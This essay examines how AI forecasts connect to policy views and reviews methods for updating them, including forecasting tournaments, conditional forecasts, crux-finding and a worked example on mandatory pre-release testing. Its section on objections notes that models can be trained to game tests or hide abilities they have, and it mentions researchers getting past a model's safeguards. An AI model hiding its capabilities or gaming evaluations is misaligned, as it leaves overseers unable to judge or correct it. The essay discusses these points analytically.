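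The guests' views show how loosely forecasts and policies can be connected. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a more than 50% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about 20%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to call for a serious plan. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause, and Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially. Even if Erdil came to share Kokotajlo's forecast, he might still expect a pause to fail.

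### A journalist's retraction

In 2026, Dylan Matthews retracted an opinion he had published in Vox in 2015. That year he attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people there were worried about AI. He wrote that the movement risked turning away from the poorest people and from animals towards speculation about a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

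Matthews says he wrongly assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks these institutions predict less well than he had believed. He also blames his distrust of anything that sounded like futurism. His biggest change is that he gives more weight to people who expected powerful AI early, such as Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 proved very accurate. Another is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, but actual investment was heading for $650–700 billion.

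He limits the lesson, noting that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, often made predictions that went badly wrong, and that the people he now trusts disagree among themselves. He remains extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow 30% a year, though in 2015 he would have dismissed the idea outright.

In his essay, Matthews changes his forecast and his view of whom to believe, but he takes no new position on regulation, export controls or pauses. The essay comes closest to policy on where charities should spend their money, since he no longer thinks the movement's attention to AI was a wrong turn. He has an interest in that question, because he now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. Still, admitting a public mistake is hard for a writer, and he gives reasons that readers can check.

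Matthews's essay may put slightly too much trust in people who predicted AI's progress well. They have earned trust about its progress, but the 2022 existential risk tournament found almost no link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Matthews has good reason to listen to their warnings of danger, but their success in predicting capabilities is much weaker evidence that those warnings are correct.

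### Economists and job loss

Economists have traditionally doubted that machines cause lasting unemployment, because earlier technologies created new jobs as they destroyed old ones. Many now treat large job losses from AI as a serious possibility, as in the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for rapid AI progress. But the researchers asked each person only once, so their survey does not measure how many had changed their minds.

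There is little sign that economists' policy views have changed, even if their forecasts have. Most economists in the survey favoured retraining and better unemployment insurance, which economists supported long before chatbots existed. An economist who has raised their estimate of the chance of mass job loss from 2% to 15% may reasonably want to expand these programmes without adding new ones. To detect such a change, researchers would need to ask how much money each programme should get.

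## Methods for updating policy views, and how well they have been tested

Economists may have changed their views on AI and jobs in 2026, but nobody can measure the change because nobody recorded those views precisely beforehand. Most methods for improving how people update their views begin with such a record. People put a number on a belief, say what would change it, or return to it on a schedule. Psychologists have tested some of these methods in experiments on topics other than AI. Researchers have tried others on AI, but it is too early to know whether they work.

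| Method | Effect on accuracy | Effect on policy attitudes | Tried on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting training, with small and frequent revisions | Training improved it | Not measured | No |
| Taking part in a forecasting tournament | Not the aim of the experiment | More moderate | No |
| Considering the opposite | Less biased judgement of evidence | Not established | No |
| Conditional forecasts | Not yet known | Not measured | Yes |
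| Conditional trees, a way of finding cruxes | Not yet known | Not measured | Yes |
| If-then commitments | Untested | Untested | In use |
| Scheduled public revisions | Untested | Untested | In use |

### Training and small, frequent revisions

The strongest evidence comes from a world politics forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 participants who forecast alone and could revise their answers at any time. It measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. Accuracy scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

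| How people revised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small steps, often | 0.292 |
| Large steps, often | 0.374 |
| Small steps, seldom | 0.394 |
| Large steps, seldom | 0.432 |

Forecasters who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Those who made frequent revisions started no better than anyone else but improved as they took in more news. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and revised by an average of 11 percentage points each time, while other forecasters made two and revised by 20 points.

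Small updates are mostly a sign of a good forecaster, and copying them would not make a bad forecaster better. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts as if everyone had made updates 30% smaller, the errors grew by up to 4%. Updates 20–30% larger would have reduced the errors by about 0.3%.

The organizers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training in starting from base rates (how often similar events have happened), combining sources and revising forecasts. The training improved accuracy by 8–10% in each of the four seasons. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts in steps 12% smaller than those of untrained forecasters, which accounted for an estimated 29% of the benefit, though the share could be anywhere from 9% to 55%.

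These results may carry over poorly to AI. Atanasov and colleagues warn that they may not apply where large shifts are common, as in sport or drug trials, where a single result can sharply change a forecast. Monthly AI benchmark scores suit small revisions, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis called for a large one from anyone who had thought it decades away. The tournament also asked mostly Americans about foreign events, so they had little reason to defend a political side, and it did not measure their policy views.

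### Tournaments and political moderation

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes measured policy views in an experiment described by Harford (2018) in *Why good forecasters become better people*. They randomly assigned volunteers to either a forecasting tournament lasting months or a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce within 100 days that America was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. At the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies than the control group. They also thought their opponents less extreme, according to a summary by the forecasting company Good Judgment.

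Harford suggests that forecasting may moderate people's views because it shows them the gaps in their knowledge. Earlier studies found that people became more moderate after trying to explain how a policy actually works. Forecasters also have to imagine how an outcome they think unlikely could come about. Tournaments also require more precise claims. The abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) gives the example of people who say that Trump will either start a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers. In a tournament, they have to divide their probability between such outcomes. Tetlock and colleagues explain in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, so a forecaster whose prediction fails can still say that the event nearly happened or is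 still to come.

This is the best evidence that a method can change policy views, but more moderate views are not necessarily more accurate. If the evidence supports an extreme policy, a method that makes people more moderate moves them away from the right answer. Harford similarly argues that centrism is not always a virtue.

The result also seems to conflict with the 2022 existential risk tournament, which changed few minds. One difference is that Mellers and colleagues asked about events that were settled within months, so people found out when they were wrong. Participants in the 2022 tournament will not learn in their lifetimes whether AI causes extinction by 2100.

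Disagreement among teammates does not seem to make forecasts more accurate. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen 2023), an undergraduate thesis supervised by Tetlock and Cory Clark, studied 518 ordinary people who forecast trends in the climate, the economy and war. Each person then read forecasts from five supposed teammates, which Chen had adapted from experts' answers. Some people saw five similar opinions and others saw five diverse ones. Diverse opinions did not improve accuracy, and people who saw similar ones revised their forecasts more often. The exercise took at most about 90 minutes, so it does not show how months of exposure would affect forecasts.

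### Considering the opposite

Two of the researchers behind the 1979 death penalty experiment later looked for ways to reduce the bias they had found. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people judge evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted some participants to consider the opposite possibility, through either instructions or materials that made it more obvious, and asked others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair.

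A plausible reason is that most people already think they are being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task. A supporter of chip controls who dismissed DeepSeek's R1 because it relied on old chips can ask whether she would have mentioned the old chips if R1 had failed. If she would have taken a failure as proof that the controls work, she has been treating either outcome as confirmation of her view.

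The method costs nothing and takes a minute, but the evidence for it is narrower than for forecasting training. The 1984 experiments measured how people judged evidence, not whether their later forecasts came true. They also don't show whether the effect lasts or extends to policy views.

### Forecasts that depend on a test result or scenario

A conditional forecast lets a group find out in advance whether a piece of news would bring its members' views closer together. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with ten superforecasters and eight people experienced in AI research or forecasting. They asked how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, which counts both larger computers and better methods. At three times the speed, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in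 the six years from 2018.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removes most of the disagreement, almost entirely because one side moves. That side's shift from 8% to 18% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' ratio is almost exactly 1, perhaps because they already expected AI to do such projects if progress sped up.

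Both the superforecasters and the experts thought their forecasts would hardly change if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. Even a tenfold acceleration in AI progress would not have settled their disagreement about its consequences. The superforecasters' median chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, was below 0.5%, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed faster progress, but the gap remained. People might therefore agree on when a law triggered by faster AI research should take effect without agreeing on whether it is needed.

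METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. The pilot also recorded how people expected to react to a result, which may differ from how they actually react.

LEAP, the institute's panel of experts, has made similar forecasts with more people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from 19 May to 10 June that asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities:

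| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Based on this table, someone who thinks a strict licensing law is justified only if the risk by 2050 exceeds 3% should oppose the law if progress proves slow and support it if progress is rapid. The panel did not ask whether its members would follow such a rule.

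In one LEAP forecast, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI's next annual figures will therefore be weak evidence about whether progress is slow or rapid, years before the scenarios resolve.

### Asking what would change an expert's mind

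A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked people directly about possible surprises. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from members of CFR and partner institutes, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents estimated how concentrated the most advanced AI would be in 2035 and how well countries would coordinate their rules. They then rated how far each of seven events would shift those estimates if it happened within three years.

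More than 70% thought that a serious AI accident or a binding treaty would lead to more coherent rules. More than 65% thought that a freely released model as capable as the best models would spread advanced AI to more countries and groups. If there were protests against AI, 44% expected more coherent rules as a result and 35% expected little effect.

Experts in CFR's survey *AI and the Next Global Order* could name events that would change their forecasts, but they were not forecasting their own support for any policy. The survey asked about the likelihood of only one of the seven events, a binding treaty. An event that would greatly change a forecast but almost certainly won't happen is a poor crux, and the answers cannot show which of the other six events fit that description.

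The summary article, Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, says that over 70% consider an accident "the most likely trigger for change". But CFR asked respondents which way an accident would push events, not which trigger was most likely, and about as many gave the same answer for a treaty. CFR could learn much more by surveying the same people again after one of the seven events happens.

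The Forecasting Research Institute has a more exact way of finding cruxes, called conditional trees. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change that person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely AI-caused extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

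The value of information is how much the answer to a question should reduce someone's uncertainty on average. By this measure, questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective, scored 6.34% out of a possible 100%. The best question from the websites scored 0.28%. People who follow popular AI forecasts are therefore mostly following questions whose answers would tell these eight forecasters almost nothing about the risk of extinction.

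The method is slow and expensive, because the researchers had to conduct more than 20 interviews and write 75 precise questions. Nobody knows yet whether the forecasters will update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking when the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

Language models could reduce the effort of finding events that would shift a forecast, but so far they are weak at it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market and asked them to propose an event in the coming month that would shift the odds on each one. It then measured how far the market price moved when the event was settled. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average of 0.016 bits (a unit of information), compared with 0.007 for moments picked at random and 0.129 for the best moments in hindsight. Scores rose with general ability,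 so newer models may do better.

One of their cases shows how much the wording of a crux matters. After jewels were stolen from the Louvre, traders bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model's crux was the arrest of a suspect, and another's was an arrest followed by charges. The police arrested two men on 25 October and the price moved sharply, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when traders had already reacted to the arrests, and the second crux scored 0.002 bits.

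### Commitments and scheduled revisions

An if-then commitment names a step that a company or government will take if AI shows a certain ability. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promises stronger protections as models become more dangerous. In May 2025 the company applied a stricter level of protection to Claude Opus 4 before it had decided whether the model had reached the threshold requiring it. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Some LEAP forecasters expected the Act's enforcement powers, which took effect in August 2026, to be the earliest way for a government to block a model's release.

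Commitments that settle in advance how to respond to a development could work even if nobody changes their mind. Almost nothing is known about whether they do, because no study compares how companies with and without them reacted to the same surprise. Companies can also rewrite their own commitments. By contrast, officials had published no threshold before the controls of 12 June 2026, so outsiders could not check whether Fable 5 had crossed one.

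Another habit is to revise forecasts in public at regular intervals. The AI Futures Project does this with its AI timelines, explaining what changed and grading its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. A regular schedule requires forecasters to report when a quiet quarter has moved their forecast later, which they could avoid if they wrote only after dramatic news. Nobody has tested whether regular public revision makes forecasters more accurate. Publishing could make them more stubborn, since they have a reputation to defend.

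### A worked record for mandatory testing

Suppose an adviser is deciding whether to support a law requiring independent testing of the most capable models before release. She writes down three cruxes in May 2026. All the numbers except the first are invented.

The first crux is danger. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, and the adviser counts the harm as $100 billion.

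The second crux is whether the tests work, meaning that they would prevent half of such events. She is 60% confident that they do, and assumes that otherwise they would prevent none. The third crux is cost. She expects testing to delay each major model by about a month, at a total cost of $4 billion up to 2031.

If the tests work, the law's expected benefit is 0.16 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $8 billion. The law costs $4 billion, so she should support it if she is more than 50% confident that the tests work. At 60% confidence, she supports it.

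She then lists what could happen in the month after the next tested model is released, with the probability of each result if the tests work and if they don't:

| Result | If tests work | If they don't | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find a serious flaw, the company fixes it, and nobody finds another | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 87% |
| Nobody finds a serious flaw | 45% | 50% | 0.9 | 57% |
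| Someone finds a serious flaw that the testers missed | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 27% |

The three results have a 31%, 47% and 22% chance, and her later beliefs, weighted by those chances, average 60%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Only the third result would end her support. A colleague who is 30% confident and accepts the same likelihoods would move to 66%, 28% or 10%, so only the first result would lead him to support the policy. They disagree about the policy today, but would agree after either the first or the third result.

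Her likelihoods are probably too extreme. The table gives her about 0.15 bits of information, roughly nine times as much as the best model's cruxes provided in the test by Dai and colleagues. Real evidence about whether a policy works is usually weaker than her likelihoods imply.

Anthropic had tested the safeguards on its Fable 5 model with Britain's AI Security Institute, but researchers at Amazon got past them. In the June 2026 dispute over the flaw, officials treated it as serious, while Anthropic called it minor because other public models could do the same.

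If the flaw was serious, this is the third result and the adviser's confidence should fall to 27%. If it was not, the first or second result occurred. Unless the institute publishes what it found, she cannot tell which. Together they had a 90% chance if tests work and a 60% chance if they don't, so her confidence should rise to 69%. Her new belief is the average of 27% and 69%, weighted by how likely she thinks it is that the flaw was serious:

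| Chance that the flaw was serious | Confidence that tests work | Supports the law? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59% | Yes |
| 46% | 50% | Undecided |
| 75% | 38% | No |

Her support now depends on whether she believes Anthropic or the officials, and she did not record which she would believe. She could have avoided this by naming a judge beforehand, or by defining a serious flaw as one that lets a model do something no other public model can do. Even so, the record has narrowed a broad argument about regulation to a question of fact that experts could settle.

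It also shows how she could avoid changing her mind. At 38%, she might say that the episode shows how dangerous these models are and raise her estimate for the first crux from 16% to 22%. The benefit of working tests would then be $11 billion and her threshold would fall to 36%, so she could keep supporting the law. But LEAP asked its experts after Anthropic had announced Mythos, so most of them already knew about the danger. Unless the Amazon researchers found something new, she would be counting the same news twice.

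The third crux hardly changed. The controls lasted 18 days, which is within the month she had allowed for. If testing took twice as long as she assumed, the cost would be $8 billion, and she should oppose the law no matter how well the tests work.

### Objections to written thresholds

Companies can train a model to pass a test without giving it the ability the test is meant to measure, or train it to hide an ability it has. In METR's pilot, one participant expected some training to the test on RE-Bench, "even if unintentional". Tests that companies have not seen are harder to game, as are open-ended projects like the month-long ones that the forecasters found more informative. People can also game the choice of threshold. For example, an opponent of licensing can promise to support it after a very unlikely event. Asking how likely the event is, as well as how much it would change their view,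 exposes this, because a promise that depends on a 1% chance will probably never take effect.

Surprises often fall outside the list. CFR's seven events did not include a government switching off a commercial model, which happened four days before the survey closed. Even a well-chosen question can be too narrow to cover what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when America, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. The order of 12 June did not count because Fable 5 was already public.

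A list of possible events still helps when something unlisted happens, because the beliefs behind it still apply. The adviser never listed "Amazon finds a jailbreak", but she had written down how often testers would miss serious flaws if testing worked, and the new event is relevant to that estimate. For an unlisted event, she can also ask someone who opposes the law to estimate the likelihoods before she does, which is a way of considering the opposite.

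A harder problem is that conditional forecasts do not show what a policy would cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The forecast may be right only because a bad economy helps the Democrats win.

The same thing could happen with testing laws. Suppose that half of all years are dangerous, with a 40% chance of a serious incident, and half are safe, with a 10% chance. Testing halves both risks. Governments respond to danger by requiring testing in 80% of dangerous years and 20% of safe ones. Incidents then occur in 17% of the years with testing and 16% of the years without it. An accurate conditional forecast would make the law look slightly harmful, even though testing halves the risk in any given year.

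LEAP's table has the same limit. A 5% risk under rapid progress and a 1% risk under slow progress does not mean that a law slowing AI would cut the risk by four percentage points, because rapid progress may be more likely when companies are reckless, and the law might not make them careful. Forecasters can reduce the problem by holding more conditions fixed, for example by comparing only dangerous years, but each added condition requires more forecasts.

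People can't learn what to value from such a record. The adviser's threshold of 50% comes from setting $4 billion of delay against $100 billion of harm. Someone who thinks a government should never need to approve software would not accept any threshold, just as many opponents of the death penalty are unmoved by evidence that it deters murder. Writing the threshold down at least shows whether people disagree about probabilities or values. If two people agree on every probability and still disagree about the law, arguing about the latest model won't resolve their disagreement.

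### AI forecasters

The main practical obstacle is the labour involved, and AI could remove much of it. According to Alexander, AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecaster can answer at once and be asked again after every release. An adviser could ask an AI forecaster to estimate every likelihood in her table before she knows the result, then compare its estimates with her own.

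About a year before Alexander wrote, in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Answers to questions about cause and effect are even harder to check, because nobody can rerun history without a particular law. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Success in the game would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the systems understand the effects of real laws.

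AI forecasters are weakest at predicting AI progress, the subject that matters most here. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and it solved two. He says that both have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts doubt that this reflects a problem specific to AI. An adviser can reasonably rely on an AI forecaster more for the cost of a delay than for the pace of AI. Forecasts about testing laws also raise a possible conflict of interest, because the companies that build the leading models would have to obey those laws.
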